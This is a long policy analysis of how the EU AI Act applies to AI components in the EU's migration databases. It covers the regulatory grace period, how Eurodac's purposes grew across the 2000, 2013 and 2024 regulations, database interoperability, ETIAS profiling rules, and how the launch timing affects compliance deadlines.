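Governments negotiated these rules for systems that they run themselves. The Council of the EU's 2022 note records that France reworked the provisions on justice and home affairs throughout the draft, and that the member states' telecoms and home-affairs attachés examined the result in April 2022. Home-affairs officials, whose colleagues use the databases every day, therefore helped write the rules for policing and migration. They know the technical constraints better than most people, and ministries normally comment on laws that affect their work. Visa applicants had no comparable role. But governments' self-interest cannot fully explain the exemption, because the Commission wrote it before they began to negotiate, and they eventually accepted a deadline.

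Most people in the visa, asylum and border databases are foreigners who cannot vote in EU countries, so politicians lose little by making them wait for the Act's protections. The Act's treatment of different groups fits this explanation. Many benefit claimants can vote, and the welfare tools that score them must comply after a significant redesign and will appear in a public register. The tools that score travellers inside the databases get neither safeguard. Even Parliament wanted to give the databases twice as long as other public systems. But technical complexity could produce the same pattern, and the Schengen Information System also holds alerts on EU citizens, so the evidence of motive is only suggestive.

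Fines are a further difficulty because they mostly move money within the public budget. The Council's 2022 text capped fines on EU institutions at €500,000 for breaking the Act's bans, while a company could have paid €30 million or 6% of its worldwide turnover. Legislators later tripled the limit for EU institutions, but it remains small. Weak fines may lead public bodies to take a deadline less seriously when it arrives, though they do not explain why the deadline is late.

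### Public and private polluters compared

In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro tested whether public bodies obey regulations as well as companies do. They studied two American laws that apply to both, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act.

Konisky and Teodoro predicted that public bodies would break the rules more often than companies and that regulators would punish them less. They reasoned that a company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while the manager of a public utility has to persuade politicians to raise the money. A company that breaks the rules also risks fines, lost business and even closure. A regulator can hardly close a town's only water supply, and if it fines the utility, the townspeople pay. Public bodies also have political allies who can change the rules for them.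 The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal disputes over its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption through legislation.

Konisky and Teodoro examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Public bodies owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. They chose these facilities because the public and private ones do much the same work. They also controlled for differences such as earlier violations, state, year, and local poverty and unemployment.

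| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation of air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious violation of air rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Financial penalty for an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
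| Formal action for a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The absolute differences are modest. In a given year, public ownership raised the probability of an air violation by about one percentage point. It added roughly one health violation for every fifty water utilities, and one monitoring violation for every five or six.

The evidence on violations is stronger than the evidence on punishment, where only the result for financial penalties is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the result for water utilities still counts because their data cover almost every recorded case. This removes the worry about an unrepresentative sample, but chance can still affect which utilities a regulator punishes over four years. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of large polluter, public facilities still had more air violations, but the difference was no longer significant.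 An earlier study of water utilities by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro reply that its detailed results are broadly consistent with theirs.

The study is an imperfect analogy for AI in government. It compares public bodies with companies that do the same job, and no company runs an asylum database. Most of its public bodies are local utilities under state and federal regulators, whereas the EDPS is an EU body that oversees EU agencies. Both American laws were decades old and had working inspectors and measurable limits. The study measures compliance with rules already in force, so it is not evidence of what a grace period does.

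The study gives one reason for patience. If public managers need political approval for every large expense, they may need a budget cycle or two to pay for a redesign. But the study also suggests that time alone will not produce compliance, since the public facilities had known the rules for years and still broke them more often than private ones. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky said that privatisation was one possible solution, but that others included stronger incentives and practical help for public agencies.

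### Duties that could start earlier

Almost all the practical reasons for delay apply to changing a system, but several of the Act's duties only require an authority to describe a system it already runs or to watch it more closely.

Registration is the clearest example of a duty that doesn't need a long exemption. A welfare agency knows which scoring tool it uses and why, and it can enter this in a register without changing the software or renegotiating a contract. Even a full entry should not take four years. Telling claimants about the tool may take only a paragraph in a letter, and the agency can take a few weeks to name an official to oversee it. Police and migration tools can be registered in the closed section of the EU database, which already meets the security objection to registration.

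An impact assessment is harder to complete. The agency can describe whom the tool affects, what could go wrong and how people can complain, but it may not know the error rates if the supplier never measured them. It could still complete a first version that lists what it does not know, and it could reuse parts of its data-protection assessment. A small town might reasonably get a few extra months and a template.

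A longer delay for logging requirements is fair only if the system doesn't already record its operations, because a developer may then have to rebuild part of it. Otherwise, the agency only has to store the records.

An agency can also test a tool for bias without redesigning it, if it can compare the tool's results for different groups of people. Without technical standards, the agency may not know how large a difference is acceptable, but it can measure the difference now. A deadline like 2030 is easiest to justify for requirements that force an agency to reconstruct old training records, replace a model or rebuild a shared database component.

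Setting earlier dates for the easier duties would complicate the law, because the duties refer to one another. For example, an authority's registration depends on the provider's, so existing systems would need a simpler form of registration. More paperwork could also take staff away from fixing systems, and an agency might document a fault years before the AI Act required it to correct it.

The last of these objections is weaker than it seems because other laws apply in the meantime. A claimant who learns that a score exists can complain to the data-protection authority, and an inspector with logs can find out what the tool did. A court can ask why an agency kept using a tool after measuring a bias in it. The inexpensive duties would therefore make existing law more useful during the delay, when people depend on it most.

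An early date alone would not be enough. In the American study, the largest gap between public and private water utilities was in monitoring violations, such as failing to take samples on time or to report problems. Konisky and Teodoro attribute failures in these procedural duties largely to management. If European authorities behave similarly, some will neglect registration and record-keeping however little they cost. Someone would have to check which agencies had failed to register their systems, and smaller agencies would need help registering.

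## How Eurodac grew from an asylum register into a migration database

Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, is one of the Annex X databases whose AI components may have until December 2030 to comply with the AI Act. The number of purposes for which governments can use it has grown from one in its founding regulation of 2000 to ten in the regulation that took effect in June 2026. Data-protection regulators supervised the database throughout, and legislators published every change to its rules, so its history helps show how much an AI law could do about this kind of expansion.

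The EU built Eurodac to apply the Dublin Convention, a 1990 treaty that EU regulations have since replaced. Under the Dublin rules, one country is responsible for each asylum application, often the country where the applicant entered the EU. When someone applies for asylum, an official takes their fingerprints and sends them to a central computer, which compares them with prints from other countries. A match, known as a hit, shows where and when another country registered the applicant. The official can then ask that country to take over the case.

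### The 2000 regulation

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (2000) limited the database to the Dublin rules. Eurodac began operating in January 2003 on these terms:

| | 2000 regulation |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Deciding which country is responsible for an asylum application |
| People | Asylum applicants; people caught crossing an external border irregularly and not turned back; people found staying illegally (comparison only) |
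| Minimum age | 14 |
| Data | Fingerprints, sex, country, place and date of the application or apprehension, a reference number and administrative details |
| Storage | Applicants: 10 years. Irregular crossers: 2 years. People staying illegally: none |
| Who may search | Authorities chosen by each member state, for the Dublin rules only. No searches for criminal investigations |

Eurodac's records contained no names, so a search had to start with someone's fingerprints. A country could see only the records that matched. Once a country had recognised an applicant as a refugee, the database blocked that person's data and returned a negative result even if the prints matched. The Council planned to decide five years after the launch whether to unblock or erase these data, based on statistics about refugees who applied again in another country.

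These limits covered only the shared database. A government could also store the prints it had taken in a national database and use them there under national law.

### Police access in 2013

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013) replaced these rules from July 2015. Its main change was to let police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, search the database.

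| | 2013 regulation |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Deciding which country is responsible for an asylum application; police and Europol searches about terrorism and other serious crime |
| People | The same groups as in 2000, plus applicants for subsidiary protection, a status for people who face serious harm but do not qualify as refugees |
| Minimum age | 14 |
| Data | Largely as in 2000, plus dates of transfers, departures and removals |
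| Storage | Applicants: 10 years. Irregular crossers: 18 months. People staying illegally: none |
| Who may search | Authorities chosen by each member state, for the Dublin rules; police and Europol, with fingerprints only, in a specific case and after other databases have failed to identify the person |

Detectives who found an unknown fingerprint at a murder scene, for example, first had to compare it with their national fingerprint database, then normally with those of other member states, and then, where the law allowed, with the EU's visa database. If none of these identified the person, they could send a reasoned request to search Eurodac to a verifying authority. This authority could belong to the same police organisation but had to act independently. It checked that there was an overriding public security concern and that Eurodac was likely to help substantially. In an emergency,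 the authority could check the request after the search, but the police had to erase the results if the search was unjustified.

The regulation also unblocked refugees' data. Asylum authorities could now see hits for people who already had protection, and the police could receive those hits for three years after a country granted protection. Units that dealt only with national-security intelligence could not request searches.

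While some other changes in 2013 expanded the authorities' powers, the storage period for data on irregular crossers fell from two years to 18 months. Countries still had to erase a person's data early if that person received a residence document or left the EU.

### The 2024 regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), which has applied since 12 June 2026, changed far more. Peers (2024), a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London, notes that it lengthened Eurodac's list of purposes, which now includes general support for the asylum system.

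| | 2024 regulation |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Running the asylum system; resettlement; control of irregular immigration; child protection; police and Europol searches; correct identification of people in linked databases; travel permits; visas; statistics for policy; temporary protection |
| People | Asylum applicants; people in resettlement and humanitarian admission schemes; irregular crossers; people staying illegally; people brought ashore after a rescue; from June 2029, people with temporary protection |
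| Minimum age | 6 |
| Data | Fingerprints, facial image, names, nationality, sex, date and place of birth; where available, identity document details and usually a colour scan; for some groups, a security flag, a rejected asylum claim or help with voluntary return |
| Storage | Applicants: 10 years. Irregular crossers, people staying illegally, rescued people and people admitted through resettlement: 5 years. People refused resettlement on certain grounds or who did not consent to it: 3 years. Temporary protection: 1 year, renewable |
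| Who may search | Asylum and immigration authorities; visa and travel-permit officials, who can only read the data; police and Europol, with fingerprints, facial images, names or document details, in a specific case and normally after checking other databases |

Eurodac's expansion has probably affected people staying illegally in the EU the most. Until 2026, each country could choose whether to compare their fingerprints with the database, and Eurodac did not store those fingerprints. Every country must now register these people, and Eurodac stores their data for five years. The storage period for people who cross the border irregularly has more than tripled. Their records used to be erased when they received a residence document, but now the records are only marked.

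A government can also use the record to help deport someone. It may send Eurodac data to the authorities of another country, such as the person's country of origin, to identify them and obtain a travel document. It must inform the person that it may do this, and it may not reveal that they applied for asylum. Under the 2013 rules, countries could not share Eurodac data outside the Dublin system.

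Several conditions for police searches are also looser. The police no longer have to check the visa database first, and they can skip the national databases if a shared EU identity store shows that Eurodac holds a record on the person. A match elsewhere no longer prevents a Eurodac search, because legislators wanted to catch suspects who use several identities. The police can search data on people with protection for as long as Eurodac stores it, instead of for three years. The rules no longer explicitly bar intelligence units, but any authority that requests a search must still be responsible for fighting terrorism or serious crime.

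The regulation sets a much lower minimum age for fingerprinting and adds new safeguards for children. Specially trained officials must take the fingerprints, and a relative or representative should accompany the child. Officials may use proportionate coercion as a last resort if other laws permit it. The police may use data about a child under 14 against that child only if they have additional grounds to consider the data necessary.

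The EU gives temporary protection to large groups of people fleeing a crisis, and first did so after Russia invaded Ukraine. Countries will start entering people with this status into Eurodac on 12 June 2029, except Ukrainians protected under the 2022 decision or its extensions. By June 2028, the Commission must assess the rule's expected impact and, if appropriate, propose amending or repealing it. This is a better way to expand the database than most of the other changes, because the review comes before data collection.

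### The start in June 2026 and the figures for 2025

Eurodac failed on the morning the new rules took effect. The Dutch immigration service confirmed that the problem arose during an update, and its spokesperson believed that several countries had the same trouble (Nieuws.nl, *Storing Eurodac op eerste dag migratiepact*, 2026). That evening the service said that the system was working again and that it expected little delay to asylum procedures (Nieuws.nl, *Storing Eurodac opgelost, meldt IND*, 2026). The outage supports one argument for long deadlines, which is that a faulty update to a shared system can disrupt asylum offices in several countries at once. It doesn't show how accurate the database is or how it affects rights.

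In 2025 Eurodac found more than 210,000 cases of asylum seekers already registered in another EU country, according to Euractiv's *Eurodac-Daten stellen die EU-Migrationsvorschriften auf die Probe*. Foxe (2026), in *Asylum applicants to Ireland surged on EU fingerprint database*, reported that Ireland's hits surged to 2,315 that year, even though the number of people seeking asylum there fell sharply. Ireland also takes part in the new system. Although the regulation's preamble states otherwise, Ireland later opted in, as the European Commission confirmed in *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2100* (2024).

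These numbers come from the last full year under the old rules, when Eurodac compared only fingerprints and the minimum age was 14. They are evidence that the original purpose still matters a great deal, but not that the new purposes were necessary. There may also be fewer people than cases, because someone who applies in three countries can produce several hits. Since June 2026 the database has linked all of each person's records, which should make it possible to count people properly.

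A hit also does not settle which country will handle the case. Euractiv points out that tracing someone and deciding who is responsible are separate problems, and the southern countries where most migrants arrive have their own complaints about the system. Better data can show which country should take a person back, but that country may still not cooperate.

### The critics' case

Critics of the expansion include the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula, a group of legal experts who objected in a letter, and Border Criminologies, a research network at the University of Oxford. They argue that legislators have not shown that the changes are necessary, and that asylum and crime control are merging.

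Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law that limits privacy must be necessary and proportionate, so a database's usefulness to the police is not enough to justify it. The preambles to the 2013 and 2024 regulations describe access to Eurodac as necessary for fighting serious crime, and the ability to search with crime-scene fingerprints as very valuable. Neither preamble estimates how many cases the police could not solve without this access. Preambles do not usually include statistics, but legislators could have cited the results of earlier searches when they loosened the conditions for police searches in 2024. By then, the police had been able to search Eurodac for almost nine years, and member states had to report on those searches every year.

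The plan for facial recognition supports the critics more strongly, because legislators decided to introduce automatic comparison before they knew how well it would work. By June 2027, eu-LISA must study whether adding facial-recognition software to Eurodac is technically feasible and how reliable the results would be, including for children. But the regulation already requires the software to be introduced within a year of the study's conclusion, and countries have been collecting the photographs since June 2026. Officials can look at a photograph after a fingerprint hit, so the images have some use in the meantime.

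The argument about crime control depends partly on whose fingerprints are in the database. If an asylum seeker leaves a fingerprint at a crime scene, the police may find a match in Eurodac. They will usually find no match for a citizen without a criminal record, because no comparable EU database holds citizens' prints. The asylum seeker is therefore more likely to become a suspect than the citizen, even if both behave in the same way. The regulations require the Commission to examine whether police access has led to indirect discrimination.

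The new security flag also brings the two fields closer together. A country must record that someone could threaten internal security if a security check shows that the person is violent or unlawfully armed, or if there are clear indications of involvement in terrorism or certain other serious offences. The flag does not require a conviction, and a country may restrict the person's right to see it. The country must delete the flag if it concludes that the threat no longer exists. A flagged person's asylum claim must still be examined individually.

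Both preambles repeat the Commission's 2005 principle that the threshold for searching Eurodac must always be significantly higher than the threshold for searching a criminal database, because Eurodac holds data on people with clean criminal records. The 2024 preamble also calls for "broader and simpler access" for the police. Police searches must still concern a serious offence and a specific case, so the threshold remains higher, but the gap has narrowed without a convincing explanation.

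### The legislators' case

Legislators can reply that they made these changes openly. The last reform began in 2016, according to the procedure number in the European Parliament's *Eurodac Regulation*. The Commission amended its proposal in 2020. Member states' ambassadors endorsed the final compromise on 8 February 2024, according to the Council of the European Union's *Letter to the Chair of the LIBE Committee of the European Parliament*. Parliament voted in April, and the Council adopted the regulation in May. The EDPS gave opinions in 2016 and 2020, but its opinions do not bind legislators.

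Parliament also had more power over the expansions than over the original database. In 2000 the Council only had to consult Parliament. Statewatch's *eurodac fingerprints database* records that the Council consulted it twice and that a parliamentary report criticised the Council's version. The Council could still adopt the regulation. The 2013 and 2024 regulations both needed Parliament's approval.

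Eurodac is a poor example of function creep in Koops's sense because its expansion was openly debated. In 2013, legislators called police access "a change of the original purpose of Eurodac" that interferes with the right to private life. In 2024, they described it more mildly as "a further development to the original purpose", although the power was now wider.

Public debate can make a new purpose legitimate, but it does not give people a choice about data they have already handed over. An asylum applicant who gave fingerprints in 2012 did so under rules that allowed only Dublin comparisons, and could not have known that legislators would later approve police searches. When those searches started in July 2015, more than six years of the ten-year storage period remained, and the applicant had no realistic way to withdraw the prints.

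Legislators also gave practical reasons for the reform. Governments often struggle to identify people who have no right to stay, and a passport scan can help them obtain travel documents sooner. Legislators expected this to shorten time in detention before removal. Records of younger children may help to trace missing children or reunite families. For people with temporary protection, legislators argued that a central database with storage limits would offer better safeguards than direct data exchanges between governments.

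These reasons are fairly strong for the changes to asylum and returns, since an authority cannot process a case properly without knowing who the person is. They are weaker for police access. Finding a six-year-old's family requires a record of the child, but it does not require letting police search that record when they investigate other serious crimes. Legislators could have limited police searches to cases of missing or trafficked children.

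### What the AI Act could have changed

The AI Act sets requirements for the software that compares fingerprints, while Eurodac's own regulation determines whose fingerprints it holds and who may search them. Even if the Act had applied in full since 2000, legislators could still have lowered the minimum age, extended the storage periods and given the police access. Well-tested matching software would work just as well for deportations as for asylum claims. Its reliability might even encourage expansion by making the database useful to more authorities.

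The Charter is a more serious obstacle. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice struck down a law that required telephone and internet companies to store data about everyone's communications, because it interfered too much with privacy. The preamble to the 2024 Eurodac regulation cites that judgment. A court, unlike an AI inspector, could annul parts of the regulation on similar grounds.

Some of the AI Act's duties would also have added little, because Eurodac already had comparable ones. Since the 2000 regulation, the central system has had to record the purpose and time of each operation and the people responsible for it. Initially, a joint authority of national data-protection regulators could enter the central unit's premises at any time and inspect all its documents and data. The EDPS later took over supervision, and the 2013 regulation required an audit of eu-LISA's work at least every three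 years. Independent bodies must also audit police use every year. None of these supervisors could stop legislators from changing the rules they enforced.

The AI Act could have contributed more on accuracy. A false match can send an asylum seeker to the wrong country or make an innocent person a suspect. Under the 2013 regulation, a fingerprint expert had to check every hit immediately. Since June 2026, an expert has had to check fingerprint hits only when necessary, for instance when the two records list different sexes. An expert must still check every hit based on a face alone.

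The safety of checking fewer fingerprint hits depends on how often the software is wrong, and for whom. Eurodac may now compare the prints of a 15-year-old with those the same child gave at six, when the fingers were much smaller. If the matching software counts as a high-risk AI system, the AI Act would require its provider to find out how often it is wrong and for which groups. But for an existing component, that duty may not apply until December 2030, more than four years after countries began to register six-year-olds. Data-protection law already requires accurate data, and the EDPS could ask for error rates in an audit, though no general rule obliges eu-LISA to publish them or to test the software separately for each age group.

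The Act normally requires two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Legislators may waive this requirement for policing, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so the Act would not necessarily bring back the expert check.

The timing will matter most for facial recognition. The AI Act's high-risk list includes tools that identify people in asylum and migration procedures. If eu-LISA finishes its study in June 2027 and installs the software a year later as a new component, the software would have to meet the high-risk requirements from its first day. If eu-LISA installed it before August 2027, or could present it as a redesign of the existing matching system, the requirements might not apply until the end of 2030. In either case, the Eurodac regulation requires a study of the software's accuracy but does not set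 a minimum accuracy for countries to start using it.

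## Visa, entry and travel-permit databases and the links between them

When the new Eurodac started in June 2026, eu-LISA also switched on the first links between Eurodac and the EU's other border databases. Three of those databases mainly concern people who travel to Europe legally: the Visa Information System (VIS), the Entry/Exit System (EES) and the travel-permit system ETIAS. A fourth, the Schengen Information System (SIS), holds the alerts that officers see when they check a person or a passport.

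| Database | Started | What it stores | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIS | 2011 | Visa applications, with a photograph, fingerprints and the decision | Helping consulates decide on visas and border guards check who holds them |
| EES | October 2025 | Passport details, facial images and fingerprints of non-EU visitors on short stays, and each entry, exit or refusal of entry | Counting the days a visitor may still stay and listing apparent overstayers |
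| ETIAS | Not yet | Online applications from travellers who do not need a visa | Issuing travel permits automatically or sending applications to an official |
| SIS | 1995 | Alerts on wanted, missing or banned people and on stolen objects | Giving officers an instruction, such as to arrest someone or refuse entry |

Only ETIAS will make decisions without an official, and only favourable ones. A person must decide every refusal.

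### Police access and later purposes

The Council created VIS in 2004 so that consulates could exchange visa data, partly to catch people who were refused by one country and then applied to another. In 2008, before the database opened, a Council decision allowed police forces and Europol to search it in specific cases of terrorism or other serious crime. VIS began operating in 2011, and the police searches began in 2013. Visa applicants were therefore better placed than the early Eurodac registrants, because the rules already provided for police searches when the applicants gave their fingerprints.

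The laws that created the EES in 2017 and ETIAS in 2018 included police access. This had been a disputed addition to Eurodac, but it was now a standard feature of a new border database, and legislators no longer had to defend it as a change of purpose.

A 2021 reform extended VIS to long-stay visas and residence permits, lowered the minimum age for fingerprinting visa applicants from 12 to 6, and provided for automated risk profiling. Karaiskou and Vavoula's *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making* treats the revised VIS and ETIAS together because both will use algorithms to help officials examine applications.

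ETIAS gained new users before it had received any applications. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1356* (2024) introduced the screening of certain migrants at the EU's borders and amended the ETIAS rules. According to a summary reposted by immigrazione.it (2025), the regulation sets conditions under which the screening authorities may consult ETIAS data.

### One traveller's record in the linked databases

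Two EU regulations of May 2019 created the links between the databases. In 2018, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) had warned that connecting them would be a "point of no return", because it would change how the databases worked and how lawyers understood the principles that had kept them apart.

Suppose Leila, who lives in Tunis, applies for a French visa in 2027. The consulate takes her photograph and fingerprints, and VIS stores them with her application. The shared biometric matching service then turns the images into templates (numerical descriptions of a face or fingerprint) and compares them with templates from the other databases, including SIS.

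The name, date of birth, passport details and biometric data from Leila's visa application go into the common identity repository, which holds one file for each person in VIS, the EES, ETIAS, Eurodac or the criminal-records index. The rest of the application, such as the purpose of her trip, stays in VIS. When Leila lands in Paris, the EES records her entry and adds her identity data to the same file. The repository does not include SIS alerts.

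If the police stop Leila in the street and cannot establish who she is, they may search the repository with her fingerprints, provided national law allows it. This is a clear case of purpose expansion, because Leila gave her fingerprints to get a visa. In a serious criminal investigation, a search first shows the police only which databases hold a matching record, and they must then apply for access to the record.

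In 2029 Leila marries, takes her husband's surname and applies again with a new passport. Her fingerprints match her old record, but her name does not. The multiple-identity detector, a program that looks for such conflicts, creates a yellow link between the two records, and an official has to examine them. If the official accepts the marriage certificate, the link turns white, meaning both records lawfully belong to one person. If the official suspects identity fraud, the link turns red. A green link marks two different people with similar details, such as two men with the same name and date of birth.

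Green links could spare people from being mistaken for a namesake at every border. But yellow links will affect some groups more than others, including women who change their name when they marry and people whose names have several transliterations. The regulations require written notice of a red link, with some exceptions, and forbid legal consequences based on the link alone. Officials in other countries may still see the link and treat the traveller with suspicion until someone corrects it.

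The detector has probably not launched yet. In its account of the June launch, eu-LISA (2026) listed the matching service, the repository and a search portal that lets an official query several databases at once, but not the detector.

### How ETIAS will screen applicants

The ETIAS regulation's chapter on *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist* defines the screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". Under the chapter, the European Commission develops these rules starting from statistics, such as unusually high rates of overstaying or refusal of entry in a group of travellers, and evidence from member states. According to a document in the European Parliament's legislative records, the statistics yield sets of characteristics, which officials interpret to identify specific risks. The Commission must review the list of risks at least every six months.

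The ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, then translates each risk into indicators. An indicator may combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and type of job. It may not be based solely on sex or age, or use information that reveals race, ethnic origin, religion, disability or any of several other characteristics. A hypothetical indicator might pick out men aged 20 to 30 from a certain city who have only primary education and work in construction.

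Once ETIAS starts, its central system will check each application against these indicators, other EU databases, Europol data, Interpol lists and a watchlist. Europol and the member states enter details in the watchlist of people they suspect of a serious crime or have reasonable grounds to believe will commit one. An entry can be a single phone number or IP address. Before adding an entry, Europol or the member state must estimate how many more applications officials would have to process by hand because of it.

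If nothing matches, the applicant gets a permit, usually within minutes. If something does, the Central Unit checks that the data concern the applicant, and a member state's national unit then takes over. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) requires the national unit to assess the person individually and prohibits it from refusing a permit merely because an indicator matched. The unit can ask for more information, which may extend the procedure to 14 days, or for an interview, which may extend it to 30.

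How well these safeguards work depends on how many innocent people the indicators select. The EDPS (2021) told the Commission to define the indicators so as to minimise that number, which is hard when the behaviour they target is rare. Suppose one applicant in a thousand would overstay, and an indicator flags half of these people and 2% of everyone else. Out of a million applicants, it would flag 500 future overstayers and 19,980 other people, so about 40 of every 41 flags would be wrong. A national unit with thousands of such cases would struggle to assess each one properly.

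The statistics could also reinforce themselves. One permitted source is ETIAS's own record of refusals. If an indicator sends many applications from one city to officials, the officials will refuse some of them, and the city's refusal rate will then seem to confirm the indicator. The regulation requires the Central Unit to assess indicators before use and evaluate them afterwards. To break the loop, the evaluation would have to compare flagged applicants with similar unflagged ones.

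### What the fundamental-rights board can do

ETIAS has an unusual safeguard, the Fundamental Rights Guidance Board. Its five members come from Frontex's fundamental-rights office, Frontex's consultative forum, the EDPS, the EDPB and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board*, the board carries out regular appraisals and makes recommendations to the Screening Board, a separate body that the Central Unit must consult about indicators. The Screening Board may also ask the Guidance Board for its opinion on particular indicators.

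The board has no veto, and FRA's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets* describes its function as advisory. It began work before the launch of ETIAS, and in June 2025 its members discussed the method behind the screening rules and the criteria for checking indicators in advance. In November 2025 it issued guidance on refusals, which Riehle (2025) summarises in *Protecting Applicants’ Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch*. The guidance covers giving applicants clear reasons and access to their files, and transparency when a decision relies on algorithmic profiling.

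The board's advice on discrimination appears to conflict with the regulation. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* reports that the board gave nationality and country and city of residence as examples of prohibited indicators, because they can act as proxies for race or ethnic origin. The regulation expressly allows these indicators. One way to reconcile the two is to allow nationality only in combination with other indicators, and to reject any combination that in practice singles out an ethnic group. The Central Unit would have to test for that, but ETIAS does not ask applicants about their ethnicity. If the Central Unit rejects the board's reading, an applicant will have to take the question to court.

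### The court's limits on self-learning systems

In June 2022 the EU Court of Justice upheld a 2016 directive on a similar form of screening, but interpreted it narrowly (case C-817/19). Under the directive, airlines send passengers' booking details to national police units, which compare them with databases and with criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights group, had challenged Belgium's version of the law in 2017.

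The directive requires criteria set in advance. The court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. It added that such systems can be so opaque that nobody can explain why a passenger was flagged, which could deprive that passenger of an effective remedy.

The criteria must also take account of facts in the passenger's favour and must not discriminate, even indirectly. An official must review every match, under clear rules that keep the reviews consistent. If the passenger sues, the court hearing the case must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works. Human review had shown that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches, so the judges had reason to insist on it.

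The ruling interprets the directive on airline passengers, so it does not bind ETIAS directly. But much of its reasoning rests on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also applies to ETIAS. Mohay (2025) likewise argues that the automated filtering in ETIAS must comply with the Charter. The comparison is weaker on aims, because the court accepted passenger screening only for terrorism and serious crime with a link to air travel, whereas ETIAS also screens for people who might overstay. A court could conclude that this lesser aim justifies less profiling, or that refusing a travel permit interferes less with a person's rights than a police investigation does.

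The judgment leaves some room for machine learning. Analysts could use a model to find patterns in overstay data, and the Central Unit could then approve each indicator. Humans would still have set the criteria in advance, but their approval would mean little if they could not explain why the model had flagged a pattern.

### Fixed rules or AI

The EES counts remaining days by simple arithmetic, but modern fingerprint and face matching software uses AI because it learns from large sets of images. Using the shared service to search for an unknown person probably falls within the AI Act's high-risk list, unlike a simple passport check.

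The disagreement is about the programs in between. *Will AI “Subtly” Take Over Decision-making in the EU Migration Context?* argues that the algorithmic tools planned for interoperability can qualify as AI systems under the Act. The multiple-identity detector, for example, has to check whether two names are "similar". It could use a fixed formula for spelling differences or a trained model, and only the trained model would clearly be AI.

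It is even harder to say whether the ETIAS screening rules count as AI under the Act. Officials choose each indicator and the software compares it with an application, which resembles the human-written rules that the Act's preamble excludes. But the indicators come from statistical analysis, and the ETIAS regulation describes the result as profiling. Annex X includes ETIAS, but this does not settle the question, because the annex lists whole databases and the Act covers only their AI components.

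The court's ruling required officials to fix the indicators for screening airline passengers in advance. The more firmly they do the same for ETIAS, the easier it becomes to argue that its screening rules are not AI. By complying with the ban on self-learning systems, ETIAS could then fall outside the AI Act's duties on testing and documentation.

### The EES rollout and the ETIAS delay

In March 2025, EU home affairs ministers agreed to start the EES that October and ETIAS in the last quarter of 2026, as the European Commission (2025) announced. The EES began in stages on 12 October 2025, and eu-LISA (2026) expected the phase-in to end on 10 April 2026.

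The EES's first summer went badly, with registration taking up to a few minutes per person. Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* reported long queues and missed flights at some airports. Until September, border posts could suspend the biometric checks when waiting times became excessive. Suspending them was a sensible way to get people onto planes, but it leaves gaps in the data. If officers took no fingerprints, the EES may fail to match a visitor's entry to an exit on a new passport, and the visitor may then appear to have overstayed. ETIAS indicators are based partly on overstay statistics.

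In July, *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry Requirement* (Price, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that eu-LISA no longer thought a 2026 launch feasible. The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reported that the EU had removed the promised start date, the last quarter of 2026, from the official ETIAS website. The Commission told Which? that it would set a date "once all conditions are in place", but had not done so by mid-October. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) attributed the delay to the EU's decision that the EES must be completely stable first, and called a start before 2027 unlikely.

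### What the delay does to the grace period

If ETIAS had started in late 2026, any AI in its screening software would have had about four years before the high-risk requirements applied. A start after 2 August 2027, the cut-off for database components, could remove most or all of that time. For a high-risk component that enters service with ETIAS itself, the outcomes are these:

| ETIAS starts | The component must comply |
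|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| From 2 August to 1 December 2027 | Unclear: in December 2027 or by August 2030 |
| From 2 December 2027 | From the first day |

If airport queues delay the launch of ETIAS, applicants may get some protections years earlier than they would have with an on-time launch. These protections include testing the screening software before it is first used.

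The AI Act defines putting a system "into service" as supplying it for first use, for its intended purpose, either to the deployer or for the provider's own use. Tests with invented applications would be unlikely to qualify, because the intended purpose is to screen real travellers, but a trial with real applications might. In any case, the relevant date would be the launch, not the later date when border guards start to turn away people without a permit.

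However, a component also meets the cut-off if a supplier placed it on the market before August 2027. If a contractor delivers the screening software to eu-LISA in spring 2027 and ETIAS starts in March 2028, the agency could argue that the delivery was a commercial supply and that it has until the end of 2030. An opponent could reply that eu-LISA commissioned the software for itself and is therefore its provider, so nothing reached the market and only the first real use counts. The opponent's argument is stronger if the software was written specially for ETIAS, while the agency's is stronger if it is a standard product that the contractor also sells elsewhere.

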